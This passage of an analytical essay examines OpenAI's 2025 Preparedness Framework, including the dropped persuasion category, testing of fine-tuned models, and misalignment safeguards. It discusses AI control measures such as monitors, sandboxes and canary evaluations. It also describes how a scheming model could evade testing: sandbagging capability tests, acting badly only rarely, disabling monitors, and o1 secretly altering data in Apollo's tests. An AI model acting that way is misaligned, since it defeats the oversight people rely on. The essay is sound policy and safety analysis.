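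That leaves the path from replication to severe harm, which OpenAI's definition makes difficult to establish. A model that paid for its servers by hacking banks could fall under cybersecurity instead. To qualify under replication, a model would have to cause severe harm without using any tracked capability, perhaps through an enormous amount of ordinary fraud. There is a reasonable case for this restriction, because a model that can't hack well, help build weapons or speed up AI research has fewer ways to cause severe harm, however many copies of it exist. But OpenAI had accepted a vague account of the eventual harm for self-improvement, and by the same standard it could have tracked replication too.

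Under the 2023 framework, the ability to survive and replicate at a profit was enough for a critical rating. Under the 2025 revision, the same ability leads only to more research, unless the model also reaches a threshold in one of the Tracked Categories.

### Tests of fine-tuned models

OpenAI also changed how it would test for these capabilities. In 2023 it had promised to test versions of each model that had been fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. In 2025 it planned to test a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. It mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of how to test a model whose weights it planned to release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, as quoted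 by Goldman and Kahn. But he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which he noted it was not strictly required to do.

"Quietly" is a fair description, because the framework's own list of changes includes the added detail on how OpenAI will draw out a model's abilities but omits the narrower role of fine-tuning. Mowshowitz separately warned readers that the list was incomplete. The change may have had less effect on testing, since Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had already been ignoring the promise.

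OpenAI reasoned that tests should match the access an attacker would have. Someone who can only send a model messages can't retrain it, and if OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model, the framework may require a new assessment. This reasoning is less convincing for theft, because anyone who steals the weights can train the model further. OpenAI requires its High standard of security only for models rated High, so a model that would reach High only after fine-tuning could miss both the rating and the extra protection against theft.

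## Why was persuasion dropped, and do the reasons hold?

Persuasion is the only one of the four 2023 categories that OpenAI left off both its tracked and research lists in 2025. The company had reasonable grounds to stop tracking it, because it had learned little about severe harm from its tests and none of its models had reached the High risk level. Its case for leaving persuasion off the research list was weaker, because that list included other dangers it couldn't yet measure well.

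### What each level meant

OpenAI based its 2023 persuasion levels on the cost of persuading people. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a polished podcast, is rare because it takes a lot of human effort. A model that persuades as well as a given kind of person can do the same work for almost nothing, as often as its user wants. Each level therefore described the human persuasion a model could match.

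A model rated low was about as persuasive as a poor article. A model rated medium matched the persuasiveness of typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a random person. OpenAI compared access to a medium model to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which could help a scammer as easily as a get-out-the-vote campaign.

A model was rated high if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect elections. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI called this a superhuman threat and a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy.

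The gap between medium and high was very wide. A good trial lawyer is more persuasive than a random stranger but doesn't change a country, so a model could become more persuasive than most professionals and still be rated medium. Shortly before OpenAI published the levels, Altman wrote on Twitter that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as The Decoder reported.

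### The tests

For the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI tested whether articles and chatbots from GPT-4o changed people's opinions more than articles by professional writers did, on subjects such as abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, that put the text version just inside medium risk.

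The testers also studied GPT-4o's voice, using more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. Participants either listened to an audio clip of the model or a person, or held a conversation with one of them, and then reported which party they would prefer in a hypothetical choice. Conversations with GPT-4o had an effect of 5.74%, compared with 8.85% for conversations with a person. The model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. OpenAI rated the voice version's persuasion risk as low.

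A week later, the effect had almost disappeared in every group. Even the people who had talked with another person kept a shift of less than 2%. This is evidence that the effect of one short conversation about politics doesn't last, whether with a person or a chatbot. It doesn't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day for months.

By early 2025 OpenAI was using a different set of tests. Its *o3-mini system card* (2025) gives results for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. Its *Deep research system card* (February 2025) adds results for deep research, a system that browses the web and writes long, structured answers.

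| Test | Procedure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | People rate arguments by models and by other people from 1 to 5 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and deep research each beat a random human argument about 80% to 90% of the time |
| Political messages | People pick the more persuasive of two short social media posts by different models | o1 beat GPT-4o in 53.3% of comparisons, and GPT-4o beat o3-mini |
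| MakeMePay | The model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has just received an imaginary $100 | o3-mini without safety measures got a payment in 79% of conversations, and deep research in 36% |
| MakeMeSay | The model tries to make GPT-4o say a secret word without noticing the trick | o3-mini without safety measures won 73% of games, and deep research 24% |

ChangeMyView is named after and based on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected replies that had persuaded someone, had its models write their own, and gathered 3,000 ratings of how persuasive the arguments seemed. No model scored above the 95th percentile, the level OpenAI would have taken as a sign of clearly superhuman ability. But the raters were not the people who had posted the opinions, and nobody checked whether the models' arguments changed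 anyone's mind. The test of political messages has the same weakness, and it compares models only with each other.

MakeMePay and MakeMeSay involve a conversation, so they come closer to fraud and social engineering. Their main weakness is that the victim is a language model, GPT-4o, which may be much easier or harder to fool than a person with savings to protect. The sums in MakeMePay were also small. o3-mini got only 9% of the available money and averaged about $11 per successful con.

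The results don't fit together well either. OpenAI wrote in January that more intelligent models seemed to do better at MakeMeSay. A month later, deep research matched the other models at written argument but did worse than the older GPT-4o at MakeMeSay. The tests may measure several skills that don't improve together, or how readily a model plays a game.

OpenAI acknowledged some of these limits. In the o3-mini card, it warned that using a model over weeks or months might have effects its tests couldn't capture. It rated deep research medium for persuasion and argued that the system was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign, which has more to do with the product than with how persuasive it is. It added that the influence operations it had found on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and that it was "actively working to reconsider" its approach to persuasion.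 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework seven weeks later.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained the removal briefly in the 2025 text. It said the framework covers only risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", and that risks from persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of whole systems or societies. It pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that works on recording where digital content comes from, and to its support for Florida and California legislation on the provenance of AI content.

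OpenAI planned to handle the remaining risks through its other rules. The Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate misuse, including influence operations. The company also promised to keep studying its models' persuasive and relational abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being.

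OpenAI still addresses persuasion, but it no longer rates the risk before release or sets a level at which it would have to hold a model back. Investigators can close a propagandist's account, but only after the model is in use and someone has noticed the campaign.

The other measures have gaps too. A provenance label helps a voter recognize a fake video, but it does little about a chatbot that openly identifies itself and argues well. Usage policies restrict people, so they don't cover a model that manipulates someone on its own initiative. Two Research Categories cover part of that problem, since Long-range Autonomy includes social engineering and Undermining Safeguards includes deception. Neither clearly covers a model that changes its overseers' minds through honest but extremely effective argument.

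### Persuasion and the five criteria

OpenAI did not specify which of its five criteria persuasion fails, but its reference to the definition of severe harm suggests that it is severity. The 2025 definition covers deaths, grave injuries and economic losses, so a stolen election isn't a severe harm unless the winner goes on to cause one of those. In 2023, OpenAI had treated election interference as the main danger of a high persuasion rating.

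By contrast, if a critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, it could persuade engineers to shut down a power grid or officials to start a war. The severity criterion requires a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm, whether or not present models could do so. Plausibility is the weak point, because nobody has shown that such a persuasive model is possible, and people often ignore excellent arguments.

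Persuasion could also kill thousands of people in more ordinary ways. Propaganda, for example, has helped incite massacres. This is the best-documented path, but it is also the hardest to count as a net new risk, as the framework requires, because people did it without AI. AI could still create a net new risk by making persuasion cheaper. Ten million six-minute conversations would take human canvassers a million hours. A large government could pay for that, but a small extremist group would need a model.

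Persuasion does worst on measurability. OpenAI wants evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, and winning a word game with GPT-4o is weak evidence that a model could start a civil war. An AI safety researcher who defended the removal anonymously to Goldman and Kahn similarly said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. He also thought it less clearly defined and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories.

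The remaining reason is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which Mowshowitz thought was the only technical explanation for removing persuasion. The GPT-4o results give OpenAI some support, since opinions drifted back within a week. But a temporary change of opinion can have permanent results, because a voter who is persuaded just before an election can't take back her vote if she later regrets it.

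The persuasive ability of AI models in 2025 fails OpenAI's criterion of measurability and probably its criterion of severity. Extreme persuasion, if it is possible at all, might meet every criterion except measurability. This is a reasonable basis for not tracking persuasion, but OpenAI put other areas on the research list partly because they, too, were hard to measure.

### The objections

Mowshowitz had considered the persuasion category one of the best features of the 2023 framework, and important partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He was "definitely not okay" with dropping it. He accepted that society should deal with some kinds of persuasion and that other teams at OpenAI could handle medium risks. But he thought no social response could cope with a model that could convince almost anyone of anything, even if people prepared for it.

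His most original argument was that people can usually correct a harm they recognize, but a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that nothing was wrong. It could also persuade its testers, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't very persuasive. He believed this problem would begin well below the critical level. He thought OpenAI was treating persuasion as mundane and reversible because it had been so until then.

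The best reply to Mowshowitz is that no test had come close to finding the ability he describes. In early 2025 OpenAI's models wrote about as well as good human debaters on an internet forum, and the company can restore the category if that changes. But someone has to be testing for that change, and testing should start early because a very persuasive model could talk its testers out of a correct rating.

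Mowshowitz reported that output from o3, OpenAI's own new model, called the company's argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. The recommendation is sound, though a model's opinion carries no special authority. It would have committed OpenAI to more research without requiring it to delay a release, and the company had already promised to continue some of this research. To justify leaving persuasion off the list, OpenAI would have to argue that persuasion couldn't even contribute to severe harm, which is hard to reconcile with the company's 2023 warning about controlling nation-states.

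In Fortune, Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other institutes, called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris". She said OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion might be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or those living in authoritarian states. This is a serious worry, but a single capability rating would not have addressed it well. OpenAI's persuasion tests averaged results across groups of raters, so a model rated medium could still be very dangerous to a lonely teenager. Radsch's argument supports separate protections more strongly than it supports keeping the old category.

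Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against manipulated content, thought "downgrading deception" was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply trying to increase revenue, but offered no evidence about its motives. OpenAI could answer that it had added deception of a model's overseers to its research list, though this doesn't help members of the public whom a model deceives.

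Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. Persuasion fits her description to some extent, because it was the first category in which GPT-4o had reached medium. But OpenAI kept tracking biological risk, even as it warned that models would soon be capable of serious harm in that area. If OpenAI had been trying only to avoid inconvenient ratings, it would have had more reason to drop biological risk.

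Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe took no side. He said OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators, or cover it under its existing guidelines. He added that the effect on politics was not yet clear.

### Later experiments

Evidence that chatbots can change political views has grown since OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments in which Lin and colleagues had thousands of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland debate a chatbot in writing. In the American experiment, held before the 2024 election, participants discussed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than campaigns usually achieve with video advertisements or digital flyers.

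This was a better test than OpenAI's games because it measured real voters' views of real candidates, though it measured them as ratings on a scale rather than as votes. Suppose, generously, that 4% of the people who talked to the chatbot switched sides and that one voter in ten talked to it. Then 0.4% of all voters would switch, which would change the gap between two candidates by 0.8 percentage points. That could decide a very close election if the effect lasted until voting day and the other side had no chatbot of its own.

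The experiments make it more plausible that someone could use AI to persuade people on a large scale, and they show that researchers can measure persuasion better than OpenAI did in early 2025. They don't show how this could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, so someone who accepted OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm could still accept its decision not to track persuasion. The argument for leaving persuasion off the research list is harder to defend now, because the purpose of that list was to improve measurement.

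### Manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework

In April 2025 some members of the European Parliament were complaining about a similar retreat in Europe. According to Goldman and Kahn, the latest draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary instead of mandatory. A year later OpenAI brought manipulation back as a risk in a document written partly to satisfy that code.

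OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is the public safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and it also summarizes the framework that the European code requires. It covers OpenAI's most advanced models once they are available outside the company, as well as some internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation there as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. Damage to democracy therefore counts as a risk in this document even though it doesn't count as severe harm in the Preparedness Framework.

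The document requires little for manipulation in practice. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It repeats the 2025 argument that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand. Each of the other areas has three risk tiers, but manipulation has none. This leaves a gap in the procedure, because OpenAI says it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category.

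OpenAI describes loss of control in more detail. It uses the term for cases where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether because of misalignment, deception or self-improvement. In the lowest tier, a model deceives people only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to. In the middle tier, it does complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of testing and monitoring. In the highest tier, it surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except for the risks of self-improvement, but it does at least describe what a tester should look for.

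Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. DeepMind can therefore compare its models with a stated level, while OpenAI has named the risk but relies mainly on catching manipulators after a model's release.

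## Where does misalignment sit in the revised framework?

Misalignment is neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category in the 2025 framework, so OpenAI doesn't rate its models against a High or Critical threshold for it. The framework addresses misalignment in three other places. OpenAI treats a misaligned model as one of two routes by which a tracked capability could cause severe harm. It lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a possible response to findings in the Research Categories. It also wants its protections for Critical models to withstand both misalignment and malicious people.

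This is much more than the one sentence on alignment in the 2023 framework. Stein-Perlman, who had found that sentence frustrating, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI did little to advertise the change. Neither the framework's list of changes nor OpenAI's announcement of the new version contains the word "misalignment".

### Two routes to severe harm

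Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways the model's planned use could lead to severe harm. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and the result they must achieve. It plans separate safeguards for what it calls "two of the main ways": a malicious user causing the harm with the model, and a misaligned model causing it autonomously.

OpenAI combined the two ways of sorting risk, by domain and by cause, that it had used side by side in 2023. A Tracked Category is still a domain, such as cybersecurity, but OpenAI now also considers the cause of the harm within it.

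OpenAI's route for misaligned models also includes "subversion by an adversary", which would cover an attacker who hides instructions on a web page so that an agent reads and follows them. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the agent's values, but many of the safeguards against misalignment would also help here.

Mowshowitz thought two routes to harm were too few. Google's list also included mistakes and dangers that arise among several AI agents, and he was already unhappy with that list. For example, an agent might shut down a power station because it misread a sensor, with no malicious user and no goal of its own. OpenAI's wording leaves room for such cases, but the company listed no safeguards for them.

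### What a High rating triggers

OpenAI sets out safeguard guidelines for each Tracked Category. At High, they differ considerably:

| Tracked Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and Chemical | Yes | Yes, before release outside the company | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes, for release outside the company | Yes, for large-scale internal deployment |
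| AI Self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

The security controls include strict limits on who can access a model, constant monitoring of OpenAI's systems, and outside audits. They are mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model or tampering with it, although tight permissions can also limit what an agent can access.

Cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI's reason is that a model with strong hacking skills might bypass the company's monitoring or escape its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI might then be unable to track or reduce any of the other risks. The requirement therefore applies to "large-scale" internal use, but OpenAI doesn't define that term, so a trial by a few dozen employees might not count. The cybersecurity row doesn't mention misaligned models in connection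 with outside customers, whose networks an agent could also damage. OpenAI's general promise not to deploy any High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk may cover that case.

The guidelines for self-improvement are harder to defend. OpenAI treats reaching High in this category mainly as an early warning that AI research may be starting to accelerate, and wants to have invested heavily in safety and security by then. At that level, it requires only security safeguards. Mowshowitz inferred that OpenAI would be willing to sell access to any model short of a superhuman AI researcher as long as nobody could steal it. Stein-Perlman would tentatively have liked internal use of a High model to trigger the safeguards against misalignment.

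His wish fits OpenAI's earlier reasoning. The superalignment team had planned to build an automated researcher, and Leike's main concern was whether people could trust its work. An agent that helps to train the next model already has permission to edit the code, so it could weaken a safety test or plant a flaw in a monitoring program without hacking anything, while doing its assigned job. A model at the High level of self-improvement would be a step toward the system Leike described, but the framework's row for that level doesn't require OpenAI to check whether the model is trustworthy.

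OpenAI acknowledges in an appendix that "several" of the tracked capabilities are dangerous when a model can cause severe harm by itself, but the guidelines require protection in only one category. Mowshowitz noticed this mismatch and wrote that "something's not right."

### Critical models

At the Critical level, the three categories no longer differ. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it says must be robust to misalignment and to malicious people inside or outside the company.

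In 2023 OpenAI required dependable evidence that a critical model would not start critical tasks without being told to. The new provision covers every kind of misalignment risk, but it no longer commits OpenAI to showing that the model is aligned, so strong containment might be enough. The provision is also less definite, because OpenAI left the Critical standard for later. Mowshowitz, who thought most of the risk lay at the Critical level, knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate.

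OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026, it determined that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as planned. When OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, it named the same two routes to harm and applied the one for misaligned models to both internal development and external release. That goes further than the High guidelines, which mention only internal use.

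### Five ways to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm

Where the safeguards against misalignment apply, OpenAI has to block every known and plausible path to severe harm. It can do this by establishing one or more of five claims for each path. For example, a model rated High in cybersecurity that works inside OpenAI as an agent repairing software could use its hacking skills to switch off the program that monitors it.

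OpenAI could claim that the agent lacks the autonomous capability to do this. Perhaps it can write the attack code when a person guides it but loses track of the plan after a few steps on its own. OpenAI would support this claim with capability tests, so it requires neither alignment nor a safeguard. The claim will become harder to make as models improve, and the tests provide little support for it if the agent can fail them on purpose.

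Value alignment is the claim that a model applies human values in unfamiliar situations, even without instructions, and has shown very few signs of deception or scheming. Under this claim, an agent able to switch off its monitor would not do so. This is the claim closest to the superalignment program. OpenAI suggests supporting it through generalization from values learned in training and through interpretability methods that detect or control deception, both of which were part of the 2023 plan. Testers would then try to provoke bad behavior with adversarial requests and specially designed situations, and OpenAI would look for unexpected failures in the records of models already in use.

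For instruction alignment, OpenAI would have to show that the agent reliably understands and follows its instructions, even vague ones, and that those instructions rule out the dangerous paths. The suggested methods include training a model to prioritize some instructions over others when they conflict, and to recognize when it is uncertain. These methods resemble the ordinary training of OpenAI's products more than the research on superintelligence, but they raise the same question about generalization as that research, because nobody can check the agent's obedience in every situation. The instructions also have to be complete. If they forbid the agent to touch the monitor but don't mention the server it runs on, an agent that obeys them perfectly might still disable the monitor by shutting down the server.

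OpenAI can also rely on oversight. A second AI system watches the agent, people approve its riskier actions, and the company keeps logs that nobody can edit. This can work even if the agent is misaligned, as long as the overseers catch it in time. It is related to scalable oversight but happens while the agent is working rather than during training. To test it, OpenAI suggests training an "arbitrarily adversarial agent" and checking how often the monitor detects its harmful actions. This closely resembles the stress test in the superalignment plan.

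The last claim, about system architecture, is that the agent can't do the harm because it has no internet access, no useful passwords and no way to carry a plan from one task to the next. This doesn't require the model to be aligned either. OpenAI would test the barriers by attacking them itself and by running "canary evaluations", which give the model easier versions to break through. If the model can't get past a weak barrier, the real one will probably hold, provided the model was really trying.

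Of these claims, only value alignment and instruction alignment require the model to be aligned. One claim can be enough for each path to severe harm, so OpenAI could deploy a model without knowing whether it was aligned if the model was too weak, too closely watched or too confined to do such harm. Leike had treated measuring alignment as the central problem, but the 2025 framework lets OpenAI deploy models without solving it as long as the other claims hold.

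### How good is the evidence?

Stein-Perlman accepted the claim about autonomous capability, though he might have tested for different abilities. He thought oversight and architecture could work in principle but expected OpenAI's assessments to have serious flaws. He worried most about value alignment and instruction alignment, because OpenAI seemed to believe it could establish them by testing a model's behavior or looking at how earlier models had behaved. A scheming model could pass such tests by taking catastrophic actions only rarely.

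Rare harmful behavior is hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000, at random. Testers who watched it complete 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then gave it a million tasks a day, it would do something harmful in about ten of them. The testers would need to see roughly 300,000 tasks without an incident to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in 100,000. If the model could recognize a test and behave well until it was over, even that many tasks would not show how it behaves outside testing.

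Stein-Perlman also wrote that OpenAI didn't seem to consider that future models might try to subvert its safeguards. This criticism is too harsh on the oversight section, where OpenAI plans to test its monitors against an agent trained to defeat them. It is fair to the sections on values and instructions, which rely almost entirely on observed behavior. Interpretability could in principle reveal misalignment that doesn't show in behavior, but OpenAI's main published interpretability tool was still untested on misaligned models.

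Stein-Perlman also complained that OpenAI never specified how much assurance it needed. OpenAI promised in its announcement "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk, but the framework defines the High standard for misalignment as safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. He pointed out that this standard would be right for any dangerous capability at any level. OpenAI does intend to set a required result for each safeguard, and it promised to publish information about the safeguards on models beyond High. Outsiders may therefore be able to judge its standard after a model is released, but they couldn't learn it from the framework beforehand.

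Mowshowitz objected to the whole strategy of working around misalignment. If a model undermines its own safeguards, OpenAI plans to make sure that the safeguards withstand it, and this alarmed him. He argued that if a dangerously capable model is trying to get around its restrictions, the company has found a misaligned model and shouldn't be considering a release. He accepted AI control (measures that prevent harm even from a misaligned model) as one layer of defense among several, but called it "madness" as a company's main plan.

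Much depends on what OpenAI has found, because the Research Category covers ability as well as propensity, and signs of propensity vary in strength. Apollo Research had provoked o1 into trying to disable its oversight in a few cases, and a rule against releasing any model that did this might have stopped every model of that generation. Mowshowitz is right about the clearer cases, though. OpenAI doesn't describe any degree of deliberate sabotage that would lead it to withhold a model rather than rely on safeguards.

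### The clauses on Long-range Autonomy

OpenAI mentions Long-range Autonomy, the Research Category for acting without human direction, in two passages that determine the scope of the misalignment safeguards, and both are ambiguously worded.

In the cybersecurity row of the guidelines, OpenAI writes that models able to bypass its sandboxing or monitoring are a danger "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The next column requires misalignment safeguards without that condition. In the Long-range Autonomy entry in the list of Research Categories, OpenAI writes that it will "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. Although worded as a rule, this appears under the heading "Potential response", and OpenAI adds that it will decide how the category should influence its governance as the category matures.

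On a narrow reading, OpenAI must protect itself against a misaligned model only if that model is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy. A misalignment report for models that are High in other categories is a suggestion for the future. On a broad reading, every model that is High in cybersecurity needs the safeguards before large-scale internal use, and the wording about autonomy only explains why. The broad reading also requires a misalignment report for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category.

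For cybersecurity, the two readings lead to similar results if OpenAI tests carefully. On the narrow reading, the safeguards don't apply to a skilled hacking model that can't act alone. On the broad reading they do, but the model can satisfy them through the claim that it lacks autonomous capability. The burden of proof differs, because the broad reading requires OpenAI to produce evidence that the model can't act alone, while under the narrow one it could go ahead as long as it had found no evidence that the model can. OpenAI set no threshold for Long-range Autonomy and didn't promise to measure it in every model, so it might find no such evidence only because it hadn't tested for it.

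For the other two categories, the choice is between a report and nothing. Stein-Perlman thought a model that combined long-range autonomy with a High rating might trigger some work on misalignment, but he found the clauses confusing and concluded that only the cybersecurity category clearly did. Even for cybersecurity, he wasn't sure that a High rating was enough without long-range autonomy.

The broad reading fits the cybersecurity requirement better because that requirement has no condition attached, while the narrow reading fits the report better because OpenAI labeled it a potential response, which is hard to call a duty. Together, these readings would always require the safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity, but would require them for other High models only if OpenAI decides so. The question became practical in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first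 model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and a dispute began over what the cybersecurity row required.

### A model that is High only in biology

A hypothetical OpenAI model can guide someone with basic training through making a known pathogen, but it has only moderate hacking ability. It can work alone for days, ordering supplies, writing to strangers, hiring people for small jobs and correcting its own mistakes.

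OpenAI tests the model, and the Safety Advisory Group agrees that it is High in biology and below High in cybersecurity. The biological guidelines require security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before the model goes to customers, but they don't mention misalignment. The cybersecurity guidelines do mention it, but they don't apply because the model is below High in that category. An OpenAI employee could therefore give the model a week-long task, and the framework wouldn't specifically require the company to monitor what the model does.

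The Critical threshold for biology might not cover the imagined model, which needs people to do the physical work. The threshold applies to a model that can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat "without human intervention", and OpenAI would have to halt such a model's development. The imagined model might instead deceive several contractors into each doing a harmless-looking part of the work. The misaligned model's plan would then have succeeded, but arguably not without human intervention.

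OpenAI's general procedure might also cover this case. For any model rated High, staff are supposed to identify every plausible way the associated risk could come about, and one of them might think of the contractors. But OpenAI describes the associated risk for High biology as an increase in terrorism by "non-state actors" using known threats. An employee who kept to that wording would look only for terrorists, though a careful one could also include a model acting for its own reasons.

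Only the clause on Long-range Autonomy remains. Under the broad reading, if OpenAI tests the model for that ability and finds it, it must write a misalignment report. OpenAI couldn't claim that the model was incapable of acting alone, so the report would have to rely on alignment, oversight or confinement. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI doesn't have to write a report, and the framework contains no specific duty to protect anyone from this model's own actions.

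OpenAI could still choose to monitor the model. Terrorists and reckless amateurs may also be the more likely danger with a model of this kind. But if the same model became somewhat better at hacking and reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have to apply the full set of misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, even though the model's ability to help make a pathogen had not changed.

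### The case for treating misalignment as a route

OpenAI had good reasons not to create a category for misalignment. A model needs a dangerous capability to cause severe harm, whatever its goals. A hostile chatbot that can barely plan ahead is no threat to thousands of people. Waiting until a model reaches a capability threshold lets OpenAI concentrate its strongest measures on the models that could do the most damage.

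A threshold is also much harder to set for a propensity than for a capability. One successful attack shows that a model can break into a system, but how often it would do so unprompted depends on the situation. In Apollo's data-processing test, for example, how often o1 secretly altered the data depended heavily on how strongly Apollo had told it to pursue its goal. No single figure is the model's true level of misalignment, and nobody knows what percentage should count as High. Misalignment therefore doesn't yet meet OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be measurable.

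The 2025 framework is cautious in one respect, because it lets OpenAI ask what would happen if a model were misaligned without first deciding whether it is. A company that rated misalignment would be tempted to relax after a good score, but a deceptive model might have earned that score by pretending to be aligned. Despite his doubts, Mowshowitz conceded that one can't really argue with deploying a model if OpenAI can show that it can't cause severe harm under the conditions of its use.

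These arguments support making the safeguards depend on capability, but they don't explain why two of the three capabilities should trigger no safeguards. The best explanation is that hacking is the skill a model would use to escape. A model with expert knowledge of biology is still under control if it can't get out of its sandbox or disable its monitor, so safeguards against misaligned models that can hack indirectly protect against the rest. This reasoning is reasonable for a model that OpenAI keeps in a sandbox. It works less well for one that is free to hire contractors, and hardly at all for a research agent that edits the company's code as part of its job.

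The difficulty of measurement is also a weaker excuse than it was. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI described three tiers of loss of control and covered some internal use of models that might get around oversight. These tiers are less precise than a test score because they are defined in words, but so are most of the thresholds in the Tracked Categories.

### Does the framework guarantee anything?

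In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied affordance theory, which studies what an object lets or leads people to do. A speed bump discourages fast driving, for example, while a locked gate prevents entry. The researchers judged whether each provision of the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands action by OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group or its board. They found requests but no demands, and concluded that the framework doesn't guarantee any practice that would reduce risk.

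They also compared OpenAI's priorities with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 kinds. OpenAI requests systematic evaluation for parts of only three. The repository's nearest equivalent to misalignment is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. They found that OpenAI requests some research on this risk but no systematic evaluation, which is consistent with the framework's categories.

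Some of their other conclusions are less convincing. They found no demands partly because the framework is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file, which nobody has to obey. The same is true of every voluntary policy, so the finding doesn't help distinguish a careful company from a careless one. They also argued that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm because it removed that label, but OpenAI had always allowed the release of such models. Coggins and colleagues acknowledged that they had not systematically studied how the framework interacts with regulation, which is an important limit because a law can make a company's promises binding.

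OpenAI's leadership has much the same powers over the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as it had in 2023. The chief executive, or someone he designates, controls the resources for testing, makes the final decisions, and "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can still reverse them.

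Coggins and colleagues doubted the committee's independence because, they wrote, Altman was one of its leaders. They relied on the 2024 announcement that set up the committee, but Altman left it that September. Their broader point doesn't depend on him. The board has to find out about a bad decision and then act against the person who made it, as it tried to do in November 2023. Mowshowitz wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over releases and training. Under the existing rules, he wrote, "It's Sam Altman's call." Stein-Perlman didn't expect any of the other bodies to object successfully.

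Somebody has to make the final decision in any company, and a committee with a veto can be wrong too. OpenAI also promised to record the advisory group's reasoning and let employees see a summary, so there should be an internal record of any override. The leadership's freedom matters especially for misalignment because the rules on it are so loose. Without overruling a clear requirement, the chief executive could decide that an internal deployment wasn't large-scale, that a model didn't have long-range autonomy, or that a potential response wasn't needed this time.

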